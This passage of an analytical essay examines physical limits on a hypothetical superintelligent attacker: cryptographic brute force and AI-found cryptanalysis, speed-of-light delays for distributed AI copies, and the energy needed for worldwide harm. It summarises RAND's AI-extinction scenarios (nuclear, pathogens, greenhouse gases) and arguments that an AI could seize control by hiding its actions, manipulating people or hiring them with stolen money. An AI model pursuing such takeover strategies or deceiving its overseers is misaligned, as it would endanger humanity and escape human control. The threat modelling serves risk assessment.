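Goldberg (2001) pointed out a gap in Schneier's argument in *septillion operations per second*, a post to another mailing list. The limit doesn't apply to reversible computing, and Schneier's counter could run reversibly. Every value of a counter has exactly one predecessor, so moving to the next value loses no information and requires no minimum energy.

Bennett's method also works for the whole search. The computer decrypts the message with one key, checks whether the result makes sense, and runs the decryption backwards to restore its memory before trying the next key. It needs to make a permanent record only when it finds the right key.

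But known reversible circuits save energy only by running proportionally slower. Suppose a circuit could test a key in a nanosecond and spend only the Landauer energy of a single bit, which is far better than any known circuit can do. Searching all 256-bit keys with the energy the Sun gives off in ten billion years would require running each test nearly three trillion times slower, so that it took about 46 minutes. Finishing within those ten billion years would then require 10⁶³ circuits, about a million times the number of atoms in the Sun. A 256-bit key is still safe, but its safety depends on a trade-off seen in known circuits, and no one has proved that every possible circuit must obey it.

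Bremermann's limit, about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, does apply to reversible machines, but it is very loose. A computer with the mass of the Earth (6 × 10²⁴ kilograms) could process 8 × 10⁷⁴ bits per second. It would go through all 2²⁵⁶ keys in 143 seconds at one bit per key, or in 17 days at 10,000 operations per key. Goucher concluded from this limit that 512-bit keys are safe from brute force and 256-bit keys are not. The same computer would need about 5 × 10⁷¹ years to count through 2⁵¹² keys.

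Nobody could build a computer that uses its entire mass as energy. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, is a better guide to what might be possible. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth would need about 61,000 years to try all 2²⁵⁶ keys, even if each test took a single operation.

### Quantum search

A quantum computer can search with far fewer steps. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds one key among N in about (π/4)√N steps.

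The computer starts with a state that combines all N keys. Each key has a number attached to it, an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude is the probability that a measurement will give that key. At first every amplitude is 1/√N. Each round then does two things. It runs the cipher on the combined state and reverses the sign of the right key's amplitude. Then it replaces every amplitude by its mirror image about the average, which makes the right key's amplitude larger and the others smaller. After r rounds the right key's amplitude is

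sin((2r + 1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√N

This probability reaches 1 when r is about (π/4)√N. With four keys, θ is 30 degrees, so a single round finds the right key with certainty. In 1997 Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on this number of rounds by more than a constant factor if it only tests keys and doesn't use the cipher's internal structure.

For 128-bit keys, Grover's algorithm reduces 3.4 × 10³⁸ tests to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds. Valsorda argues that, contrary to what many people have concluded, this doesn't halve the effective length of a key or mean that 128-bit keys must be replaced, because the rounds have to run one after another. Dividing the keys among 65,536 quantum computers makes each one's search only 256 times shorter, since the number of rounds grows with the square root of the number of keys. Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that there is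 no better way to share the work.

Valsorda calculates what the attack would require under assumptions that favour the attacker. Each logical gate, the basic step of an error-corrected quantum computer, takes one microsecond, and the attack can run for ten years without a fault. The best circuit for AES-128 needs 232 of these gates in sequence and 724 error-corrected quantum bits. A single machine would need about 100 million years, and finishing in a decade would take 140 trillion machines. For 256-bit keys, finishing in a decade would take about 5 × 10⁵² machines, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. NIST also expects Grover's algorithm to give little or no advantage against AES.

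### Mathematical shortcuts

The limits on brute-force search protect a cipher only if the attacker has no faster method. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over the internet, is the most exposed to faster methods. It uses a public key and a private key linked by a mathematical problem, and anyone who can solve the problem can work out the private key without trying every possibility. RSA, one of the most common systems, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors, and nobody has proved that this is difficult.

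Estimates of how long factoring will take can be badly wrong. Schneier recalls that in 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, put the time needed to factor a 125-digit number at 40 quadrillion years. In 1994, researchers factored a 129-digit number in about eight months, using idle time on 1,600 computers. Better algorithms and computers made this possible without any change in the laws of physics.

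An algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 would let quantum computers factor numbers far more easily and break elliptic-curve encryption. Valsorda cites a 2026 estimate that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 70 million gates, and estimates that attacking AES-128 with Grover's algorithm would take 4 × 10²³ times as much computing. Governments and companies are therefore replacing RSA and elliptic curves with new systems but keeping AES.

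AI systems have begun to find shortcuts too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, using $100,000 worth of computing. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on Cryptography Engineering, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. More intelligence can therefore reduce the number of steps an attack needs, which more energy can't do.

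AES has held up much better. Anthropic's model also made an attack on a version of AES-128 with only 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker still needs 2⁸⁹ operations, and the victim must first encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of text chosen by the attacker. At a trillion bytes per second, the encryption alone would take 20 trillion years. Green expects ciphers like AES to be harder to break than public-key systems because their designers can make them as messy as they like, whereas a public-key system needs a neat structure with a secret way to reverse the encryption.

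In November 2026 rumours spread that AI had broken RSA. Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, reports that nobody had found a practical break. The attack Anthropic published on 30 November targeted ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards, and requires a quantum computer. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, adds that three companion papers support the security of systems of this type. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), independent researchers said the attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That physical limit protects users from this mathematical discovery, but not from a better version of the attack that needs only a few thousand quantum bits, if one exists.

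### What the refuted hypothesis means for ciphers

Genewein and colleagues call the AI-written disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis "candidate refutations". That wording now looks too cautious. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote on the blog *Computational Complexity* that the hypothesis was "toast", although he had not checked the proof himself. OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, and the mathematicians Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler proofs. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it.

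To use the new algorithms against a cipher, an attacker would translate the search for the key into a 3-SAT problem. The variables have to describe every intermediate bit of the calculation as well as the key, so AES-128 would need tens of thousands of them. With 100,000 variables, and ignoring the unknown constant in the running time, the new method needs about 2⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ steps, while trying every key needs 2¹²⁸. An algorithm would beat brute force at this size only if its exponent grew no faster than about n^0.42, where n is the number of variables. The older conjecture that Brunner and colleagues recommend would rule out such an algorithm.

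The hypothesis also never implied that any cipher was secure. Like P ≠ NP, it concerned only the hardest cases of a growing problem, while a cipher has a fixed size and needs nearly every key to be hard to find. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far away. Green mentions a less comfortable possibility that nobody has ruled out. Ciphers like AES could be secure while public-key encryption is impossible, a scenario Impagliazzo named Minicrypt.

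### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is secure even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, and its security doesn't depend on any conjecture. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message. The sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, counting A as 0, B as 1 and so on, and starting again at A after Z.

Suppose an attacker intercepts ZKCM. The key DKUT turns it into WAIT, and the key UCLI turns it into FIRE. Every other four-letter message also has exactly one key that produces it. Trying all 456,976 keys therefore gives the attacker a list of every possible four-letter message, but no way to tell which one was sent.

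Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in general in a paper of 1949. If all keys are equally likely, the probability of seeing a particular ciphertext c is the same for every message m, because exactly one key turns m into c. By Bayes' rule,

P(m | c) = P(m)

Seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any message. The proof doesn't depend on how much the attacker can compute, so it holds against a superintelligence or a computer at Bremermann's limit. Shannon also showed that secrecy this strong requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so no design can make the key much shorter than the message.

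The guarantee depends on conditions that are hard to meet:

- The key must be truly random. If a program stretches a short seed into a long key, an attacker can search for the seed, and security again rests on conjecture.
- Nobody may use any part of the key twice. Subtracting two ciphertexts that share a key cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read part of their traffic.
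- The two sides must exchange the key in advance by a secure route and keep it secret. A terabyte of messages uses up a terabyte of key.

The pad also hides only the content of a message. An attacker can still see that somebody sent it and roughly how long it is. Someone who knows what a message says can change it without the key, for example by turning WAIT into FIRE. Preventing this requires a separate authentication code, and some of these codes are also secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They need a little more shared key, which the two sides must store as carefully as the pad.

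## What does the speed of light prevent?

The speed of light limits how soon a decision made in one place can have an effect in another. In a vacuum, light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

An attacker is very unlikely to find a way around the speed-of-light limit. Measurements on entangled quantum particles agree over any distance, but nobody can use that agreement to send a message. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg (1999) considers wormholes, which are hypothetical shortcuts through space. Holding one open would require negative energy, and a theorem appears to rule out wormholes unless one of its assumptions fails.

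### How long signals take

Most long-distance data travels through glass fibre, which slows light to about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The table gives the shortest possible one-way delays.

| Distance | In a vacuum | In straight fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Across a data centre (1 km) | 3 microseconds | 5 microseconds |
| Across a continent (4,000 km) | 13 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
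| Half-way round the Earth (20,000 km) | 67 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| To geostationary orbit (36,000 km) | 120 milliseconds | – |
| To the Moon (384,000 km) | 1.3 seconds | – |
| To Mars (55 to 400 million km) | 3 to 22 minutes | – |

Real networks come close to the limits set by the speed of light. Light would take 37 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back in a vacuum, and 56 in a straight fibre. The fastest commercial cable takes about 59, and an ordinary internet connection a little over 70. Most of the excess comes from switches and from cables that don't follow the shortest path, a problem that Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* calls route inflation. Over short distances there is almost no excess. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study of Meta's AI data centres,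 gives 20 to 30 microseconds for about 5 kilometres, which light would cover in 25 in a straight fibre.

Even a superintelligence could therefore cut the communication delay between New York and London by only about half. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, concludes that communication has essentially reached its maximum speed, while computing is still orders of magnitude below its own.

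### Why a faster mind waits longer

Faster thinking makes a fixed delay more costly. In the 1999 paper Sandberg measures this with the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

which counts how many steps of thinking go by while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 10 centimetres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second and its basic step takes about a millisecond, so S is about 1. If the steps become faster and the signals don't, S grows.

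A person hardly notices a round trip of 100 milliseconds. To a mind that runs 10,000 times faster, it would seem to last about 17 minutes, and at a million times human speed, 28 hours. Machines would seem slow as well. Sandberg points out in the 2018 article that the response time of many physical systems grows with their size. A circuit breaker that takes 50 milliseconds to open would seem to take over eight minutes to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's.

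### Large, fast or tightly unified

The speed of light also limits the size of a mind. The human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. Light covers 30,000 kilometres in 100 milliseconds, so Sandberg calculates that a mind running at human speed could extend about that far before delays slowed it down. A mind running N times faster could extend only 1/N as far.

| Speed of thought | Time to act as a whole | Largest size |
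|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 milliseconds | 30,000 km |
| 100 times faster | 1 millisecond | 300 km |
| 10,000 times faster | 10 microseconds | 3 km |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m |

A mind larger than this has to either slow down or let its parts act without waiting for one another.

By the earlier estimate, a brain-equivalent at 10,000 times human speed needs about 200 Rubin accelerators, which fill roughly three racks and fit easily within three kilometres. Present networks would limit its speed long before the speed of light did. According to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a 2024 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, chips that share each calculation need at least 9 microseconds to exchange results. A language model with 120 layers and two exchanges per layer would then spend about 2.2 milliseconds waiting for each token, a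 word or part of a word. That caps it at about 460 tokens per second, perhaps 140 times the rate of human speech. If the only delay were light crossing ten metres of fibre at each exchange, the cap would be above 80,000. The lower cap is an engineering limit, and developers can already raise it by dividing the work among fewer chips.

A very large mind would need a different design. Sandberg suggests copying the brain, where low-level systems react quickly on their own and slower, higher levels intervene only when necessary. He sketches a solid computer 18,000 kilometres across whose elements switch in a trillionth of a second. Only pieces about 0.3 millimetres wide could keep their own elements in step, and a signal would take tens of billions of switching steps to cross the whole computer. He conjectures that such a machine might still experience itself as one mind, as people do.

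Empires gave power to local governors because news from the provinces took too long to reach the capital, and some governors rebelled. An attacker that delegates decisions to distant parts of itself may run the same risk. Sandberg expects the pressure to decentralise to grow if local processing speeds up and communication doesn't. A fast attacker spread over the planet would therefore consist of parts that act on outdated information about one another. This helps a defender if the parts have different goals, but copies with the same goals have much less need to confer.

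### Training and running AI across several data centres

AI companies already face a mild version of this trade-off, because few sites can supply the electricity that the largest training runs need. The chips process a batch of text, work out how to adjust the model and combine their results before starting the next batch. When a run is split between sites, the chips have to exchange those results over long distances.

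In 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described an example with 23 sites, 4,800 kilometres of fibre and 10 gigawatts of power. Each batch takes about five seconds to process, with a quarter of a second allotted to combining the results. Signal delay takes up only 24 milliseconds of that quarter second. Moving the data takes most of the rest and requires a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, is therefore a tighter constraint than signal delay, but it can be increased by spending more money.

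Bandwidth matters even more on the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 by the simplest method would take 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Developers have since trained much smaller models over the internet by sending less data.

Results from real hardware are consistent with this. NVIDIA, which sells the equipment, claims 96 percent scaling efficiency for training across separate data centres, meaning that the chips lose little output by working apart. Li and colleagues report that Meta trains models on 100,000 chips in several buildings. Meta keeps the work that needs constant communication within one part of a building, so only 11.3 percent of the traffic passes between buildings.

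Delay slows training when distant chips have to exchange data often. Li and colleagues simulated a link with a delay of one millisecond, equivalent to 200 kilometres of fibre. Training slowed sharply under one way of dividing the work, which needed 62 rounds of communication per training step. In each round, small pieces of data passed along a ring of 1,024 chips. Other ways of dividing the work lost much less speed.

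Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light "now a key bottleneck" for connecting chips tightly, although the company also trains models across distant sites. Its newest data centres have two storeys to shorten the distances inside, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites roughly 700 miles apart, so a signal between them takes at least 5.6 milliseconds. That delay is far too long for chips sharing a single calculation, but short enough for combining results every few seconds.

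Developers can also train several copies of a model that differ slightly at any moment. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, divides the chips into groups that each train their own copy. Each group sends its changes to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for slower groups. The finished models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, 16 groups spent 86 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 percent for a single group. That gain comes from tolerating chip failures, but the method also tolerates delay.

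The speed of light would not stop an attacker from training or running an AI across a whole continent. Running a finished model is easier to spread out than training one, because a copy in one city can work without exchanging data with a copy in another. Communication delay would limit training only at a much larger scale. Epoch AI estimated that a run of more than about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP could not finish within three months, however many chips were added. That limit is some 400 times the computation in its 10-gigawatt example, and Epoch AI expected that larger batches could raise it further.

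### Does distance protect a target?

The speed of light prevents a distant attacker from seeing what happens on site and responding in less than a full round trip, which takes one millisecond per 100 kilometres of fibre. This delay helps a defender only if the attacker has to respond to what happens. The delay before the attacker's first command arrives doesn't help, since nobody on site knows about the command until then.

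Power grids have some of the fastest automatic defences in wide use. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line, and if the readings indicate a fault, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. Modern relays typically detect a fault within about one cycle of the alternating current, which is 20 milliseconds in Europe. A high-voltage breaker needs another two or three cycles to interrupt the current. Backup relays wait longer so that the main ones can act first.

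For typical reaction times, the table shows how far away an attacker could be and still see an event and respond before the defence had finished. The calculation assumes straight fibre and no equipment delay, so the distances are shorter on real networks.

| Defence | Time needed | Attacker can respond first from |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag controller decides to fire | 15–30 milliseconds | 1,500–3,000 km |
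| Relay detects a fault | 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km |
| Relay and breaker disconnect a line | 60–80 milliseconds | 6,000–8,000 km |
| Person presses a button when a light comes on | 250 milliseconds | anywhere on Earth |
| Backup relay acts | 300–500 milliseconds | anywhere on Earth |
| Operator interprets an alarm and acts | a minute or more | the Moon |

The speed of light does not delay an attacker anywhere on Earth long enough to help a human defender. While an operator spends a minute working out what an alarm means, signals can make 300 round trips between the target and an attacker on the far side of the planet.

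Distance gives automatic defences some help. An attacker in Australia can't watch a fault develop in Germany and interfere before the main relay and breaker have cleared it, but an attacker in Spain might be able to. This advantage is narrow because attackers seldom need to react that fast. They can choose when to start, send a whole sequence of commands at once, or, if they have access to a relay, change its settings days earlier.

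A 2007 test showed that the attacker's distance matters little. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator of about two megawatts by repeatedly opening its circuit breaker and closing it again out of step with the grid. Generator protection systems commonly wait about a quarter of a second before acting, to avoid false alarms, and the breaker can open and close within that time. Someone attacking from another continent could send the whole sequence in advance and let equipment on site do the timing.

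### Where delay does matter

Financial trading is the clearest example on Earth of the limit set by the speed of light. Sandberg cites estimates that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, in a market where human traders can't compete on speed. A fibre cable that opened in 2010 cut the round trip between Chicago and New York to about 13 milliseconds. Microwave towers later cut it to just over 8, close to the 7.9 that light needs in a vacuum. Since nobody can go much faster, trading firms shorten the distance by renting space for their computers inside the exchanges' data centres.

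The American exchange IEX uses the speed of light as a defence. It sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This gives IEX time to update its prices before faster traders can exploit the old ones.

The speed of light also delays remote piloting. A signal takes 240 milliseconds to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, so a pilot waits at least 480 milliseconds to see the effect of moving the controls, and equipment adds more. For this reason the US Air Force has long relied on crews near the runway, with a direct radio link, to launch and land its large drones.

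Real-time remote control soon becomes impossible beyond Earth. When NASA's rover Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021, radio signals took about 11 minutes to arrive and the descent lasted about seven. By the time controllers learned that the rover had entered the atmosphere, it had been on the ground for about four minutes. The rover had to steer itself during the descent, and any machine that an attacker on Earth used against a target on Mars would also have to steer itself.

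### Copies near the target

Trading firms and NASA both deal with delay by putting the computer that makes decisions near the place where it acts. An AI system can easily do the same because it is software. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending a copy takes 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, or 37 hours over a typical home upload connection of 60 megabits per second. The attacker only has to send it once, before the attack begins, and the copy can then react as fast as its hardware allows.

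The copy needs a computer to run on, and a large model takes at least one server with several accelerators, which a substation or waterworks is unlikely to have. But the round trip to a rented server in a data centre 100 kilometres away takes only about a millisecond, and many attacks need much less than a full model on site. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant that had no internet connection. Its instructions were already in the plant's controllers. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back to the operators while it changed the speed of the machines.

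A copy that acts alone can't quickly ask the original for advice. If it thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human, it would wait over half an hour of subjective time for an answer from the other side of the world. It has to rely on the instructions and judgement it arrived with, which is a real handicap only if the situation changes in a way it can't handle.

Copies of an attacker can strike simultaneously without exchanging messages at the time. They can agree on a time in advance and read it from satellite navigation signals, which keep clocks around the world within about a microsecond of one another. Defenders who want to coordinate a response must send messages, and each exchange between continents takes at least as long for them as it would for the attacker.

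## How much energy and material does worldwide harm take?

Harming people on every continent takes energy and material, and physics lets us estimate how much in joules and tonnes.

### A scale in joules

The world's total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts (19,000 gigawatts), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. People can use much less than this because fossil fuels provide 86 percent of the total, and burning them wastes roughly two thirds of their energy, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. The table uses the full figure, which favours the attacker.

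| Event | Energy in joules | How long the world's energy supply takes to match it |
|---|---|---|
| One megaton of TNT explodes | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 minutes |
| A one-gigawatt data centre runs for a year | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 28 minutes |
| Every nuclear warhead explodes | about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8 days |
| The world uses energy for a year | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1 year |
| The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth | about 4 × 10²³ | 700 years |
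| Sunlight reaches the Earth for a year | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 9,000 years |
| The oceans boil away | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 6 million years |

Two of these figures are rough. Governments keep the power of their warheads secret, so the table uses an assumed total of 12,000 warheads averaging 250 kilotons each. Estimates for the asteroid differ by more than a factor of ten.

The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Heating a kilogram to its boiling point takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3 million. Even if the oceans absorbed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and lost no heat, they would take nearly 700 years to boil away.

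Flattening every building on Earth is also out of reach. A 250-kiloton bomb that explodes at the right height destroys ordinary houses up to about 4.4 kilometres away, an area of some 60 square kilometres. If no two blasts overlapped, 12,000 such bombs, roughly the number of nuclear weapons that exist today, would cover about 0.5 percent of the world's land. Covering all of it would take about 2.4 million bombs, with as much energy as the world uses in four years. But the most crowded 0.5 percent of the land holds well over a billion people, so today's weapons could still kill a large part of humanity.

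An attacker could not heat the planet directly either. Nearly all the energy people use already ends up as heat, and it adds only 0.037 watts to each square metre of the Earth's surface. The heat doesn't pile up year after year, because a warmer Earth radiates more energy into space.

Nobody could cause destruction on a planetary scale with the present power supply alone. An attacker would have to find a process that does far more damage than the energy put into it could do directly.

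### Releasing energy that is already stored

A match can burn down a forest because the trees hold the energy. Nuclear weapons also store the energy they release, so ordering a missile launch takes almost no energy. Splitting a kilogram of heavy atomic nuclei releases about 20 million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT.

An attacker who relies on energy that others have stored can release only as much as they stored. Taking over every existing warhead would give the attacker about 3,000 megatons. Getting more would mean building weapons, which takes factories, materials and time.

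### Organisms that copy themselves

In 1859 a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits, weighing perhaps 40 kilograms in total. By around 1950 the country had some 600 million, weighing about a million tonnes. The landowner supplied almost none of that mass. The rabbits made it from grass, which had grown from sunlight, air and water.

Pathogens multiply in the same way, using the bodies of the people they infect. Ron Sender, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated that at any one time during the COVID-19 pandemic, all the virus particles in all infected people weighed between 100 grams and 10 kilograms in total. The material for these particles came from the patients' own cells, and the energy from their food.

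Living things can also draw on more power than human industry. Plants store energy at about 130 terawatts, seven times the rate at which people use it. The energy and material an attacker starts with are therefore a poor guide to how much harm a self-copying organism could do. A disease is limited by its access to new hosts, and it stops spreading when everyone it hasn't infected is either immune or isolated.

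### Changing the Earth's heat balance

Sunlight is the largest of the energy sources in the table that are available every year. Averaged over day and night and the whole surface, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre and radiates the same amount back into space. These flows are so large that a slight change in either has a large effect on the planet.

The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so a change of one watt per square metre over the whole surface is 510 terawatts, about 27 times the rate at which humans use energy.

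The warming from such a change follows from the law that relates an object's temperature T to the power F it radiates per square metre:

F = σT⁴

Here σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. A small change in F therefore changes T by ΔF/(4σT³). Seen from space, the Earth radiates as if it were at 255 kelvin, so one extra watt per square metre warms it by about 0.27 °C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. With this and other feedbacks, the eventual warming is about 0.8 °C.

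People have already changed Earth's energy balance by about three watts per square metre, mostly by burning fuel for other reasons. The resulting gases trap heat at about 80 times the rate at which humanity uses energy.

Particles high in the atmosphere can shift the balance the other way. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it sent about 15 million tonnes of gas into the upper atmosphere, where the gas formed droplets that reflect sunlight. At their peak, the droplets reduced the energy the Earth absorbed by roughly three watts per square metre, and the Earth cooled by about 0.5 °C. Lifting that much gas 20 kilometres takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ joules, less than a megaton of TNT. Over the following year, the droplets kept out roughly ten million times as much energy. Most of them fell out of the air within about two years, whereas some greenhouse gases stay for centuries, so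 lasting cooling would require continual replenishment.

A nuclear war could do harm both through the energy stored in the weapons and by changing the Earth's heat balance. The bombs would set cities on fire, and smoke from the fires could block sunlight and cool the Earth, which is called nuclear winter. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues simulated a war that put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the atmosphere. At worst, the smoke cut the sunlight reaching the ground by about 100 watts per square metre. At that rate, the smoke would keep as much energy from the ground in about four minutes as all the warheads had released. Other researchers dispute how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise, and the result depends heavily on both.

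### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) examines whether an AI could use any of these effects to kill everyone. The three RAND researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to refute this hypothesis with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Michael Vermeer also describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

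Nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. The blasts could not reach everyone. Fires in the places with the most fuel would still make less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, because each would have to contaminate about 4,000 of the world's roughly 48 million square kilometres of agricultural land.

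That conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals, which is not a physical limit. Geist, another RAND researcher, agrees that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction. But according to The Debrief, he told a panel that a country could build an arsenal that plausibly might, through fallout and other effects, "if it really wanted to".

The result for pathogens was less reassuring. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, a disease would have to kill 99.99995 percent. No single plague in history has come close, but the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100 percent lethality. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the attacker would have to find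 and kill in some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they could not tell whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. They also said the attacker could combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons where people survived a disease.

Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer doesn't think ordinary climate change would cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But other gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and industry can already make them in bulk. He estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

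Winds spread a long-lived greenhouse gas around the planet within a year or two, so even a community isolated enough to escape a disease would get hotter. The gas also stays in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, so the attacker would have less need to track down survivors. The total amount is within the range that industry already handles, since the world makes more than 400 million tonnes of plastic a year.

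Making a few hundred million tonnes of strongly warming industrial gases would be harder than the comparison with plastic suggests. Plastic is one of the world's largest industries, but factories make only around a million tonnes of these gases a year, so the task would take centuries at that rate. The attacker's main obstacles would be getting factories and raw materials and hiding them, rather than energy. If the gases took as much energy to make as plastic does, about 80 megajoules per kilogram, 300 million tonnes would take as much energy as the world uses in two weeks.

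This may be why the researchers stopped short of calling the hypothesis false. They found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing such warming. A government could attempt the same thing without AI, and an AI would need to control a very large chemical industry before its intelligence was of much use.

Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction by any of the methods:

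- the goal of causing it;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing until it had succeeded;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

He concludes that an AI without all four would fail, though he thinks it plausible that somebody could build one with all four, perhaps by accident. Only the fourth mainly concerns energy and material. A data centre depends on power stations, spare parts and technicians, and the researchers expect its infrastructure to shut down once enough people have died. An AI that killed its maintainers too early would therefore destroy itself. Capable robots would remove that protection, so it is an engineering limit.

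The study is useful because it offers quantities that others can check instead of vague fears. Its main weakness is that it considered only three methods. It found none that was certain to cause extinction, but other methods might be, especially for an attacker more intelligent than the researchers. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, concludes more cautiously that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

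### Is loss of control enough?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that warns of threats to humanity's survival, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to their three methods. But its main argument is that an attacker can win without killing everyone. Conquerors usually show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, then rule the survivors. An AI that did this could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

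The Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and was enough to make the country surrender.

The aircraft in the bombing dropped about 97 tonnes of bombs, which would have contained about as much energy as ten tonnes of oil even if they had been entirely explosive. Fire did most of the damage, so the city itself supplied most of the energy. The huge amount of energy needed for worldwide destruction would not protect a defender against an attacker who only wanted a surrender.

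But the bombing did not defeat the Netherlands by itself. A German army had already invaded, thousands of other Dutch soldiers and civilians died in the campaign, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Other countries have fought on through far greater losses, including the Soviet Union, which lost about 14 percent of its population in the Second World War. The occupation of the Netherlands also needed soldiers and cooperative officials for five years. An AI would need people or robots to do that work, which is close to Vermeer's requirement that it control physical systems. The Observatory suggests that an AI could recruit people by manipulating what they believe, or by stealing money to hire them.

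One commenter on the Observatory's post said that it unfairly changes the question, because the RAND team had deliberately studied only ways of killing everyone. That is a fair defence of the study, but it concedes the Observatory's point about the danger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the two main paths that experts fear as people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. The figures for warheads, survivors and tonnes of gas show limits on how an attacker could kill everyone, but they are almost no help in judging how hard it would be to take control first.

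### How much does patience help?

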